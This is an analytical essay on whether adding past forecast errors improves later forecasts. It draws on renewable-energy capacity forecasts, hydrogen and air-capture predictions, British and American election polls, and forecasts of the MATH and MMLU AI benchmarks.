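The next edition, in November 2026, forecast that additions of all renewables would fall by 11% in 2026, to 733 GW. Infobae's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026) attributes the fall mainly to China, where new solar installations fell by 55% in the first nine months of the year. If the whole drop of about 90 GW came from solar, the world would add about 515 GW of solar in 2026.

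The table applies the 35% uplift to five forecasts. The errors are percentages of the forecast, before and after the uplift. The first two rows use an index because Carbon Brief gives only the percentage changes. The 580 GW figure is an illustrative reading of "slightly less" than 600 GW.

| Date of forecast | Quantity | Forecast | Later figure | Signed error | Signed error after 35% uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
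| May 2020 | Wind and solar added in 2021 | 100 | nearly 140 | nearly +40% | about +4% |
| November 2020 | Wind and solar added in 2022 | 100 | 130 | +30% | −4% |
| October 2024 | All renewables added, 2025–2030 | 4,850 GW | 4,600 GW | −5% | −30% |
| October 2025 | Solar added in 2025 | 600 GW | 605 GW | +1% | −25% |
| October 2025 | Solar added in 2026 | 580 GW | 515 GW | −11% | −34% |

Only the 605 GW figure is a measured outcome. The other later figures are the agency's newer forecasts or, for 2026, an estimate based on one. The uplift is also the average of the first two rows, so it was bound to fit them.

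The forecast for 2025 was easy because the agency published it in October. According to S&P Global (2025), Chinese developers hurrying to beat the policy deadline had already installed nearly 200 GW in the first five months of the year. The forecast for 2026 is a better test because the agency made it before the year began, as it did with the two forecasts from 2020.

Adding 35% to 580 GW gives 783 GW of solar in 2026, which is more than the agency now expects from all renewables combined. The uplift would have improved the forecast only if solar additions had passed about 680 GW, the midpoint between 580 and 783. Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) reports that GlobalData, another forecaster, also expects solar additions to fall in 2026, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the agency's estimate alone.

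In its optimistic case from October 2025, the agency assumed that governments would quickly fix problems with permits, grids and finance, and projected almost 20% more growth in renewables than in its main forecast. A 35% uplift would have gone well beyond that.

The result could be different for forecasts that the agency had recently raised. Its May 2021 forecast for 2022 was 130 on the table's index, and adding 35% again would have taken it to about 176. The second uplift would have made the forecast more accurate if the outcome was above 153, about 18% higher than the raised forecast. Solar's average growth of 35% a year makes that plausible, although the index also includes wind. An analyst who stopped adding the uplift as soon as the agency raised its numbers could therefore have stopped too early.

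### Why the uplift stopped working

Although the uplift failed in 2025 and 2026, the shape of the agency's newer forecasts suggests that it had not learned to correct its own bias. The October 2025 path was almost flat until 2029. TaiyangNews' *IEA: Solar PV Leads Global Energy Supply Growth For 1st Time* cites an earlier agency forecast that solar additions would average around 540 GW a year through 2035, which is less than the world added in 2025. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the November 2026 edition forecast 3,600 GW of new solar over six years, an average of 600 GW a year, which is almost exactly the 2025 level.

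The agency still expected solar additions to stay near their current level, as it had when Hoekstra was updating his chart. Its forecasts became more accurate because additions stopped growing, at least for a while. Adding 35% would therefore have been a mistake even if the agency had made no allowance for its past misses. The uplift was out of date, but these forecasts don't show that it would have corrected the same bias twice.

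The old bias could return if solar additions resume anything like their earlier growth, because a nearly flat forecast would again be too low. GlobalData expects additions to recover from 2027. The agency has already raised its forecast of the world's renewable capacity in 2030 slightly, from 9,530 GW in October 2025 to 9,710 GW by November 2026, despite the weak year in between. Some of the extra 180 GW may come from revised counts of existing capacity.

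### Hydrogen and air capture

Someone who had watched the solar misses might have concluded that experts underestimate clean technology in general, and some research supported this. *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research service, describes a study that found that forecasting methods underestimated progress in energy technologies and overestimated their future costs.

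Forecasts from a 2022 tournament missed in the opposite direction from the solar forecasts on two other technologies. The participants, who included superforecasters (generalists with strong records in earlier tournaments) and subject experts, predicted the 2024 cost of green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity. They also predicted how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air that year (*direct air capture*). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

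Hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The superforecasters had predicted 32 times that amount (0.32 million tonnes) and the experts 60 times (0.60 million).

The next table shows what would have happened if an analyst had assumed that these forecasters were also underestimating technology by 35%. The correction multiplies the air capture forecast by 1.35 and divides the hydrogen cost forecast by 1.35, since faster progress means lower costs.

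| Forecast for 2024 | Median | Outcome | Signed error | Corrected forecast | Signed error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen, superforecasters ($/kg) | 4.50 | 7.50 | +3.00 | 3.33 | +4.17 |
| Hydrogen, experts ($/kg) | 3.50 | 7.50 | +4.00 | 2.59 | +4.91 |
| Air capture, superforecasters (Mt) | 0.32 | 0.01 | −0.31 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| Air capture, experts (Mt) | 0.60 | 0.01 | −0.59 | 0.81 | −0.80 |

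The correction makes all four forecasts worse. A smaller one would have added less error, but any correction in this direction would have added some, because the forecasters were already too optimistic. The one-half rule doesn't help here because it assumes that the old bias applies to the new forecasts, and a record of solar installations is a poor guide to the cost of making hydrogen.

The forecaster's identity isn't a reliable guide to the bias either. The same two groups underestimated progress in AI, so an analyst who measured their bias on those questions and applied it to hydrogen would also have moved the forecast the wrong way. Across the 38 questions in this tournament with known answers, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change, much like the agency's flat lines for solar. The Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which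 concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

No source shows that the solar misses caused the optimism about hydrogen and air capture, and the Institute's account gives no cause. Forecasters may have seen Hoekstra's chart and resolved not to underestimate clean technology again, but there are other explanations. WBCSD's *Business Breakthrough Barometer Short Loop Hydrogen* (2024), from a business association, reports that hydrogen producers' costs rose after 2022, when they had expected them to fall. Costs were still high in at least one market in June 2026, when S&P Global put the cost of green hydrogen in the Netherlands at €8.53 per kilogram, though that figure applies to hydrogen that meets EU rules and isn't directly comparable with the tournament's.

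Optimism about air capture was also common outside the tournament. Herzog, Morris and colleagues argue in *Getting real about capturing carbon from the air* that many models of how to limit warming to 1.5°C assume air capture will be much cheaper and grow much faster than is realistic. Forecasters who relied on such models could have been too optimistic about air capture without considering solar at all.

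## Election polls adjusted after a famous miss

An energy agency publishes one forecast and leaves readers to guess what allowances it includes, but pollsters often publish detailed tables as well. These can show the result before and after an adjustment, so an analyst can sometimes see directly how much adjustment a poll already includes. Strictly speaking, a poll measures opinion on the days of the interviews, but most people treat the last polls before an election as forecasts.

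Three kinds of adjustment matter here. *Weighting* counts some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and region. A *turnout model* estimates how likely each respondent is to vote and gives less weight to unlikely voters. *Weighting by recalled vote* adjusts the sample so that respondents' reported votes in the last election match the actual result.

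### The British miss of 2015

Before the general election of May 2015, the final polls put the Conservatives and Labour level on 34% each. The Conservatives won by about 38% to 31%. According to a House of Lords committee report, *The politics of polling* (2018), the polls had underestimated the Conservative lead by 6.5 points. The signed error in the forecast lead (actual minus forecast) was therefore +6.5.

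The committee notes that the polls had erred in the same direction before, underestimating the Conservative lead by nearly 9 points in 1992 and Conservative support again in 1997 and 2001. An analyst in 2015 could therefore have made a good case for adding several points to the Conservative lead at the next election.

The polling industry commissioned an inquiry into the miss. *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls* (Sturgis, Baker and colleagues, 2016) concluded that the main cause was unrepresentative samples. The pollsters had interviewed too many Labour supporters and too few Conservatives, and their weighting did almost nothing to correct the imbalance. A late swing to the Conservatives explained at most about one point of the error, and inaccurate turnout estimates were not a major cause.

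Some pollsters disagreed about turnout. In Opinium's final poll, 81% of respondents seemed set to vote. Opinium's *Differential turnout between polls and the election* compares this with an actual turnout of 64%. People who answer polls are unusually interested in politics, and some who say they will vote don't. Both make polls overcount voters from groups that usually stay at home, such as the young, who leaned towards Labour.

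### What the pollsters changed

Each company made its own corrections before the next general election, which came early, in June 2017. The British Polling Council's *How Have The Polls Changed Since 2015?* (2017) describes each company's changes. Most pollsters had changed how they estimated turnout, and several had also changed their samples or made more use of recalled vote.

In Opinium's poll of 11 April 2017, 28% of respondents said they had voted Conservative in 2015 and 28% said they had voted Labour, although the Conservatives had won by more than six points. Opinium therefore began weighting its samples by recalled vote to match the 2015 result.

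ComRes decided that turnout was the critical problem, although the inquiry had found otherwise. It stopped relying on what people said about their chances of voting and predicted turnout from their age and social grade instead. When it applied the new model to its final 2015 poll, the Conservatives had a five-point lead, close to their actual lead. Ipsos MORI also reported that its new turnout filter would have made its 2015 polling more accurate.

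These tests could show that an adjustment was about the right size for 2015, but not that the pollster had found the cause of the error. If a sample contains too many Labour supporters, and Labour supporters are often young, giving young people less weight will bring the result closer to the truth even if the pollster had estimated their turnout correctly. A correction for the wrong cause may fail once the real cause changes.

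Sturgis and Jennings (2017), in *Who will turnout and who will not?*, made a similar objection two days before the 2017 election. Many pollsters were now making aggressive adjustments to bring the turnout implied by their samples closer to a realistic level. In effect, they were using inaccurate turnout probabilities to compensate for having interviewed too many likely voters.

ICM corrected for the same bias in several ways. It set quotas for how people had voted in 2015 to interview the right mix, then weighted by recalled vote to match the 2015 result exactly. It also weighted by interest in politics and adjusted turnout by age and social grade to match 2015. When people revealed neither how they would vote nor how they had voted before, it assumed that they were 20% more likely to be Conservatives and 20% less likely to be Labour supporters than the people whose past vote it knew. Each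 step was defensible alone, but better quotas reduce the error left for the later steps to remove. A pollster who sizes every step by the 2015 miss can therefore correct for it several times, even if no outside analyst adds an uplift.

### What the adjustments cost in 2017

The final polls of 2017 gave the Conservatives an average of 43.7% and Labour 35.8%, according to the British Polling Council (2017). The result was 43.5% to 41.0%. The average Conservative lead in the polls was 7.9 points and the actual lead was 2.5, a signed error of −5.4. The polls missed by nearly as much as in 2015, but in the opposite direction, and the Conservatives lost a majority that most polls had suggested they would keep.

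In its final poll, Ipsos MORI (2017) found the Conservatives and Labour level on 41% among everyone who named a party. The company then removed people it thought unlikely to vote, adjusted for those who overstate their chances of voting, and used the newspapers people read to assign a party to those who had refused to answer. These corrections produced a headline Conservative lead of eight points, 44% to 36%.

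The 41% for Labour was correct before the adjustment and five points too low after it. The Conservative figure improved, from 2.5 points too low to half a point too high. The poll had understated the Conservative lead by 2.5 points before the adjustment and overstated it by 5.5 points afterwards, so about 30% of the eight-point adjustment would have given the correct lead. Ipsos (2017) acknowledged after the election that its sample had been more accurate without the correction for overstated turnout.

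ICM's turnout adjustment raised the Conservative lead in its figures from six points to 12, according to the House of Lords committee. The unadjusted lead was already 3.5 points too high, so even a small adjustment in that direction would have increased the error. The full adjustment increased it to 9.5 points.

Sturgis and Jennings compared polls from the last weeks of the campaign with and without turnout weighting. The next table gives their figures for eight pollsters, whose interviews ended between 24 May and 1 June, alongside the lead in each company's final poll. The figures before turnout weighting include the usual demographic weights and any weighting by recalled vote. A negative lead means Labour was ahead.

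| Pollster | Lead before turnout weighting | Lead after | Points added | Lead in final poll | Signed error of final poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 3 | 12 | 9 | 12 | −9.5 |
| Ipsos MORI | −3 | 5 | 8 | 8 | −5.5 |
| ComRes | 5 | 12 | 7 | 10 | −7.5 |
| Panelbase | 1 | 8 | 7 | 8 | −5.5 |
| Kantar | 6 | 10 | 4 | 5 | −2.5 |
| Opinium | 6 | 10 | 4 | 7 | −4.5 |
| YouGov | 2 | 3 | 1 | 7 | −4.5 |
| Survation (phone) | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 | +1.5 |

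The pollsters whose turnout weighting added most to the Conservative lead generally had the largest errors in their final polls (the correlation across the eight is about 0.8). The weighting added five points on average, and the final polls overstated the lead by an average of 4.75. If each adjustment was still the same size in the final poll, removing it would have left an average lead of about 2.3 points, almost exactly the actual result. This estimate is rough because some pollsters changed their methods or saw their figures move in the last week, but it suggests that turnout weighting accounts for most of the error.

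Survation made no new adjustment, and its final poll was the closest of the eight. It had less reason to change than its competitors. Its last phone poll of 2015, which it did not publish before the count, had put the Conservatives on 37% and Labour on 31%, close to the result. It used the same method in 2017. If an analyst had corrected Survation's 2017 poll for the industry's average miss of 6.5 points, a bias the company did not share, the Conservative lead would have risen from one point to 7.5, making a good poll as wrong as the average one.

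### Whether the old bias had gone

The published polls overshot because of their adjustments, but the adjustments were not much larger than the old bias. The Conversation's *Why 2017 UK election polls underestimated Labour* (2017) reports that the unweighted answers in the final polls gave the Conservatives an average lead of about one point. Adjustments raised that lead by seven points, slightly more than the 2015 error of 6.5 points.

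In 2015 the raw answers and the headline figures gave the same result on average, and both missed by about 6.5 points. In 2017 the raw answers missed by only 1.5 points. If they had still been as biased as in 2015, the published 2017 polls would have been nearly right. Most of the overshoot therefore came from correcting a bias that had shrunk, and only a little from choosing too large a correction for the 2015 bias.

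Raw answers are an imperfect substitute for a raw forecast, because some pollsters deliberately interview more people in certain areas and have to weight them down again, and no pollster would publish unweighted figures as its estimate. The Sturgis and Jennings comparison avoids this problem by removing only the turnout weights. It also shows that these weights added several points, up from less than one in the 2015 campaign.

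Observers disagreed about why the bias had shrunk. The Independent's *A year ago, the opinion polls fooled us* (2018) argues that the pollsters had fixed their samples after 2015, and would have been roughly right if they had made no further adjustments. Sturgis and Jennings were less sure that the samples had improved, because the share of respondents who said they would vote was still far too high.

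The other explanation is that voters changed. The House of Lords committee blames turnout models that assumed people would vote in the same pattern as in 2015, whereas people under 50 were more likely to turn out and much more likely to choose Labour. The BBC's *How wrong was the election polling?* noted that the number of voters had generally risen most in places with young populations. However, the British Election Study, a long-running academic survey, later found no surge in turnout among the youngest voters, which casts doubt on the popular story that students voted in unusually large numbers.

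Under either explanation, adding the old error again would have been a mistake. An analyst who added 6.5 points to the published average would have predicted a Conservative lead of 14.4 points, which was almost 12 too high. Even adding it to the raw answers would have given a lead of 7.5, an error of five points, compared with 1.5 for the raw answers alone.

A week before the election, Anthony Wells, a research director at YouGov, explained in *The pollsters' experimental election* (2017) that pollsters who assumed the turnout pattern of 2015 were showing large Conservative leads, while those who relied mainly on what people said about voting were showing smaller ones. His own company's latest poll showed a small lead, but he still expected a Conservative majority of around 70 seats. He wrote that no one knew which method was right.

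Turnout models were unlikely to account for all of the 2015 error. *Twilight of the Polls*, a review of misses in Britain and the United States, finds that polling errors have most often come from unrepresentative samples, poor weighting and undecided voters who moved mostly to one side. Turnout models and late swings mattered less. Pollsters could have taken that record as a reason to be wary of a turnout correction worth seven or eight points, but they could not have used it to work out how many points to take off.

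### British polls after the overcorrection

By the 2019 election, several companies had withdrawn their changes. According to the British Polling Council, ICM no longer weighted to a fixed level of turnout for each demographic group, ComRes had dropped its turnout model, and Ipsos MORI had stopped matching turnout to the 2015 pattern by age and housing tenure. The final polls underestimated the Conservatives by 1.4 points and overestimated Labour by 0.5, so they understated the Conservative lead by only 1.9 points. If an analyst had subtracted 5.4 points from that lead to correct for the 2017 error, the estimate would have been 7.3 points too low.

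The older bias came back in 2024. The final polls underestimated the Conservatives by 2.8 points and overestimated Labour by 4.0, so they overstated Labour's lead by 6.8 points. The error was almost the same in 2015, and using it to correct the 2024 average would have removed nearly all of the 2024 error. But an analyst would have had to ignore the two elections in between, with no obvious reason to do so.

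The changes pollsters make after a bad miss have often worked for a while. *Polling booths*, published in Significance, describes a cycle in British polling. Polls failed badly in 1951, 1970, 1992 and 2015, and pollsters adopted new methods each time. Errors were lower at the following elections, then rose until the next failure. So an overshoot like the one in 2017 can follow a well-known miss, but it isn't the usual result.

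### American polls in 2016 and 2020

In the 2016 US presidential election, the final national polls gave Hillary Clinton a lead of about three points over Donald Trump, and she won the national vote by two. The errors were more serious in states such as Wisconsin and Michigan, where Trump trailed in the polls but won. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, found in its 2017 review that many state polls had included too many graduates and had not weighted by education to compensate.

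Many more pollsters weighted by education in 2020, yet the error grew. FiveThirtyEight's final national polling average had Joe Biden ahead by 8.4 points, and he won by 4.5. The average therefore underestimated Trump's margin against the Democrat by 3.9 points, compared with about 1 point in 2016. In a 2021 review, AAPOR called the national polling error the largest in 40 years. It ruled out missing education weights and late-deciding voters as the main cause, but said it could not determine the cause from the available data. One possibility was that the Trump supporters who answered polls differed from those who didn't.

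American pollsters knew the size and direction of their error but not its cause, which made the next correction harder to choose. British pollsters had an official explanation for their 2015 error, though some rejected it. Many American pollsters turned to weighting by recalled vote, which can correct a political imbalance in a sample without explaining how it arose.

### How recalled vote changes a poll

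In 2020 Biden won about 51% of the vote and Trump about 47%. Suppose 55% of respondents in a 2024 poll recall voting for Biden and 43% recall voting for Trump, and 5% of each group now intend to switch sides. If we ignore everyone else, Kamala Harris leads Trump by 10.8 points. Weighting the sample to match the 2020 result cuts her lead to 3.6 points.

The second figure is better if the poll really contains too many Biden voters, but the published table doesn't show whether it does. After an election, more people tend to recall voting for the winner than actually did. If false memories explain the whole surplus of Biden voters, the sample was sound and the adjustment moves the lead seven points in the wrong direction.

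In 2019 Kantar adjusted the recalled-vote targets in its British polls because people who had voted Labour in 2017 were especially likely not to report it. The adjustment helps only if the pollster has a good estimate of how people misremember their votes, for example from records of what the same respondents said just after the previous election.

### The argument before November 2024

In October 2024 Nate Cohn, chief political analyst of the New York Times, wrote that American pollsters had widely adopted recalled-vote weighting since 2020 and that it was affecting their results. Polls that used it tended to resemble the 2020 election, while the others showed a somewhat different political map, closer to that of the 2022 midterms.

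Some analysts expected another miss in the same direction, because nobody had found a way to reach the Trump supporters who refused to answer polls. Others thought the pandemic had caused much of the 2020 error, because Democrats were more likely to be at home and willing to talk, or that pollsters afraid of underestimating Trump a third time had overcorrected. Both kinds of error had precedents, since British pollsters overcorrected in 2017 and American pollsters' adjustments failed to fix the problem in 2020.

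FiveThirtyEight's final average gave Harris a national lead of 1.2 points. Trump won by 1.5, so the average overstated her margin by 2.7 points. He also beat the site's final averages in all seven main swing states. The pollsters had not overcorrected. If their raw forecasts still had the bias of 2020, their adjustments removed about 30% of it.

Adding the 2020 error of 3.9 points to the final average would have turned Harris's lead of 1.2 into a Trump lead of 2.7. That is 1.2 points from the result, less than half the published average's error. RealClearPolitics, another site that averages polls, had Biden ahead by 7.2 points in 2020 and Harris by 0.1 in 2024. Adding its own 2020 error would have reduced its 2024 miss from 1.6 points to 1.1. The uplift would have helped in both cases, even though it overshot, because pollsters had removed less than half of the old bias.

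Recalled-vote weighting is a doubtful explanation for the smaller error. The final national poll by the New York Times and Siena College did not use it and found Harris and Trump tied, closer to the result than the average was. One poll could be lucky, so a fair test would need the same pollsters' 2024 figures with and without the adjustment, as Sturgis and Jennings had for Britain. The drop from 3.9 to 2.7 points could also reflect the end of the pandemic or ordinary variation between elections.

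The November 2026 midterms are only a weak test of whether the remaining bias persists. Trump is not on the ballot, and polls for the 2022 midterms were unusually accurate even though polls in 2020 and 2024 underestimated him. Accurate polls in 2026 would therefore not show that pollsters had solved the problem for the next presidential election.

### Adding the last miss to the next poll

The next table applies the simplest uplift, the full error from the previous general or presidential election, to five sets of final polls. A positive error means the polls underestimated the Conservative lead or Trump's margin.

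| Election | Error of the published polls | Error at the previous election | Error after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain 2017 | −5.4 | +6.5 | −11.9 |
| Britain 2019 | +1.9 | −5.4 | +7.3 |
| Britain 2024 | +6.8 | +1.9 | +4.9 |
| United States 2020 | +3.9 | about +1 | about +2.9 |
| United States 2024 | +2.7 | +3.9 | −1.2 |

The uplift improves the forecast in three of the five elections but makes it much worse in the other two. The average miss, ignoring direction, rises from 4.1 points to 5.6. Adding only half the previous error gives an average of 4.7, still worse than adding nothing. Five elections are too few to establish a rule, and the 2017 British election accounts for much of the difference.

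The size of the earlier miss did not predict the direction of the next one. Britain's error of 6.5 points preceded an overshoot, while America's error of 3.9 points preceded another miss in the same direction, and Britain's error of 1.9 points in 2019 preceded a larger one in the same direction. The published adjustments were more informative. By early June 2017, readers could see from them that turnout weighting had doubled the average Conservative lead from five points to ten, though it had barely changed the lead two years earlier. This was a strong reason not to add another 6.5 points, although it didn't prove that the polls were too favourable to the Conservatives.

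## Forecasts of the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, 2021 to 2025

People who forecast AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models, often learn within a year whether a correction worked, while pollsters wait years. Forecasters were far off on two of these tests, MATH and MMLU, in 2022. They learned of their errors within days and then forecast the next year's scores.

MATH consists of problems from American high-school mathematics contests, and the model has to produce the answer itself. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test of subjects from high-school to professional level, on which guessing scores 25%. Both looked hard when they were new, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI. The best model scored about 7% on MATH, while computer science students scored between 40% and 90%. MATH's creators thought that models would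 need better algorithms, not just more computing power, to make substantial progress. On MMLU, the best model scored 44%, while experts scored about 90% in their own fields.

### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley whose group had created MATH, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score that any model would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000. Besides MATH and MMLU, the contest covered Something Something v2, which tests whether a model recognises actions in videos, and adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether it recognises small pictures altered to fool it.

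| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter, which explains some of their overconfidence but not why their central forecasts were so low. Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than they did. He also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to predict the MATH score for 2026. The score a model reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

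The fourth benchmark, adversarial CIFAR-10, is a reason not to treat this as a bias in AI forecasts generally. An analyst who raised all four forecasts, believing that AI always moves faster than forecasters expect, would have made the CIFAR-10 forecast worse.

The size of the MATH miss also depended on when Google published Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%. It did so on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted, when the previous best score was about 7%. If Google had waited a day, the forecasts would have officially been too high. The miss was real, since the model existed, but a bias estimated from this one result is extremely noisy.

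### What forecasters predicted for 2023

Steinhardt published the results within days and urged other researchers to register forecasts for the following year. He registered his own on 17 July. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) explains his reasoning, which came from a one-hour exercise with his research group.

The group listed ways to improve on Minerva's MATH score. Minerva generated many answers to each problem and chose the most common one, so a better way of choosing could easily add 8 points, and perhaps as many as 25. Training on more mathematical text might add 5 points, and a better-trained underlying model might add 4. Steinhardt's median estimate was that the score would rise 21 points, to 71%, if a large company tried to improve it.

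He also extrapolated from the rise in scores since March 2021, about 2.9 points a month, which would take them to 85% by June 2023. On other benchmarks, progress had usually slowed after a large early gain, so he assumed 60% of the earlier pace, which again gave 71%. He put the chance of no significant progress at 12%. Finally, he noted that he had underestimated progress before and "should potentially adjust upwards".

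His first median was 71%. The median on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was 74%, so he moved his own to 73%. He gave a 10% chance to a score below 55% and another 10% to one above 90%.

For MMLU, he noticed that DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but Minerva was much better at the science and mathematics questions. Using the better model for each subject would have scored 74.2%. He estimated between 79% and 85% by adding further improvements or extrapolating the trend, and settled on a median of 82%, close to the Metaculus forecast.

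The Hypermind forecasters were more cautious. In mid-July their medians for June 2023 were 64.1% on MATH and 72.5% on MMLU. The MMLU median was lower than the score already achievable by combining the two existing models, and Steinhardt said at the time that it seemed too low.

The best scores in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. He judged Metaculus's forecasts to be slightly better than his own. The MATH result was within Hypermind's range for that benchmark, but the MMLU result was far outside Hypermind's range for the second year in a row.

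Steinhardt also judged the contest, which he admitted was "a bit sketchy", though neither result was a close call. He did have to exclude some higher MATH scores. The paper that reported the 69.6% score included a method that scored about 10 points more, but its developers had trained it on data that the rules didn't allow.

### Adding the 2022 miss to the 2023 forecasts

An analyst could not correct these forecasts for the 2022 miss by adding it in percentage points. The MATH miss was 37.6 points, and adding that to a forecast of 73% gives 110.6%.

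Odds avoid this problem. The odds of a right answer are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, so a score of 75% means odds of 3. The 12.7% forecast implied odds of 0.145, and the 50.3% result implied odds of 1.012, about seven times as high. The analyst can therefore multiply the odds in the next forecast by seven. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which fits the earlier formulas for uplifts:

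bias = ln(0.503/0.497) − ln(0.127/0.873) = 0.01 + 1.93 = 1.94.

Steinhardt's 73% has log-odds of 0.99. Adding 1.94 gives 2.93, which converts back to 95%. For MMLU, the shift from 57.1% to 67.5% is only 0.44 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.6. The table shows the 2023 forecasts adjusted by each test's own miss, with errors in percentage points.

| Forecast for June 2023 | Median | Result | Signed error | After adding the 2022 miss | Signed error after |
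|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Steinhardt | 73% | 69.6% | −3.4 | 95.0% | −25.4 |
| MATH, Metaculus | 74% | 69.6% | −4.4 | 95.2% | −25.6 |
| MATH, Hypermind | 64.1% | 69.6% | +5.5 | 92.5% | −22.9 |
| MMLU, Steinhardt | 82% | 86.4% | +4.4 | 87.7% | −1.3 |
| MMLU, Hypermind | 72.5% | 86.4% | +13.9 | 80.4% | +6.0 |

On MATH, the uplift turns three fairly good forecasts into very bad ones. The Steinhardt and Metaculus forecasts were slightly too high, so any upward correction would have made them less accurate. The Hypermind forecast was too low, but about an eighth of the uplift would have corrected it.

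On MMLU, the same method improved both forecasts. Hypermind's error in log-odds was 0.88, twice the previous year's, so the full uplift removed only half of it.

The MATH comparison depends somewhat on the rules. With the excluded method, the result would have been about 80%, still much closer to Steinhardt's median of 73% than to the full uplift's 95%. Soon after the deadline, researchers reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Readers of Steinhardt's evaluation disagreed about whether that should count, because the contests behind MATH ban calculators. If it had counted and arrived in time, the full uplift would have been very slightly closer than the median.

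### Allowance or higher starting point

Minerva had raised the starting point on MATH from about 7% to 50.3%, so forecasters would have given much higher numbers for 2023 even without an allowance for bias. The MATH rows are therefore not clear evidence of double correction.

Hypermind's forecasts allow a rough test, because the 2021 contest had also asked about 2023. Its forecasters then expected MATH scores to rise from 12.7% in June 2022 to 21% a year later, which multiplies the odds by 1.83. If they had learned nothing from the miss and expected the same growth from the new starting point, multiplying Minerva's odds by 1.83 would give their new forecast, 64.9%. Their actual median was 64.1%.

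The match could be a coincidence, since the forecasters did not have to reason in odds and the group may have changed between the two years. But the new starting point can account for all of the 43-point rise in the forecast for June 2023 over that year, so there is no sign of an embedded adjustment.

On MMLU the Hypermind forecasters seem to have become *more* cautious. In 2021 they expected the score to rise from 44% to 57.1% in less than a year. The same growth in odds from 67.5% would have given a forecast of about 78% for 2023, but they forecast 72.5%.

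A participant in the contest, commenting on Steinhardt's evaluation, suggested that the group's error might have arisen partly because Hypermind displayed the current score beside each question, which might have drawn less informed forecasters towards it, and that others may have left old forecasts in place. The participant had also declined to forecast MMLU after learning GPT-4's result months before the public did, which kept a well-informed forecast out of the group's. Metaculus's MATH question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), had no outdated forecasts of this kind because it opened four days after Google published Minerva's score.

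Steinhardt meant to allow for his past misses, and his written reasoning gives some idea of how much. Both of his estimates for MATH came to 71%. Including a 12% chance of no progress lowers the median to about 69%, so publishing 71% implies that he added about two points for those misses. Deferring to Metaculus added two more. These four points equal about 0.2 in log-odds, a tenth of the old miss.

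Some of the allowance may be built into his other judgments, such as the assumption that progress would continue at 60% of its earlier pace. Even so, the total could not have been anywhere near 1.94. Subtracting 1.94 from the log-odds of 73% would give a raw forecast of 28%, far below the 50.3% that Minerva had already scored. Even if he had privately expected no progress at all, moving from 50.3% to 73% would have been an allowance of only half the old miss.

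The uplift therefore failed on MATH mainly because it was out of date. The 2022 miss came from a single jump that forecasters had not foreseen. Once they could see that jump, even an unadjusted forecast was fairly accurate for the next year. Applying the whole uplift to Steinhardt's forecast would have double-corrected slightly, but most of the uplift would have allowed for a second jump like Minerva's, which did not happen.

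### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger group of forecasters faced similar questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament also produced the over-optimistic forecasts for hydrogen and air capture. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who worked through four stages, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

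Tournament participants forecast MATH and MMLU scores for 2024 and 2030, both before and after discussing them. The typical first forecast dates from July and the typical final one from October, so many people first answered at about the time Minerva appeared. The superforecasters' first-stage 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, which means they thought it very unlikely that any model that year would score more than slightly above what Minerva had already achieved.

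Participants raised their forecasts at the final stage, and some knew about the Hypermind contest by then. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* quotes one who cited the 12.7% forecast and the 50.3% result as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

The groups still underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute later calculated the probabilities the groups had given to the actual results, shown in the table. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension with long passages. The last row refers to AI systems reaching gold-medal level in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

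| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these are the probabilities each group gave to progress at least as fast as what happened, an unbiased group's would average about 50% over many such questions. Four questions are too few to measure the bias precisely, particularly because faster progress in language models would affect all of them. But all eight probabilities are below 50%, and the superforecasters gave a lower probability than the experts on every question.

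This difference seems specific to AI. Across all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Steinhardt suggests that the AI experts may have done better at the first stage because they heard about Minerva in time, but that can't explain the difference at the final stage, more than three months later.

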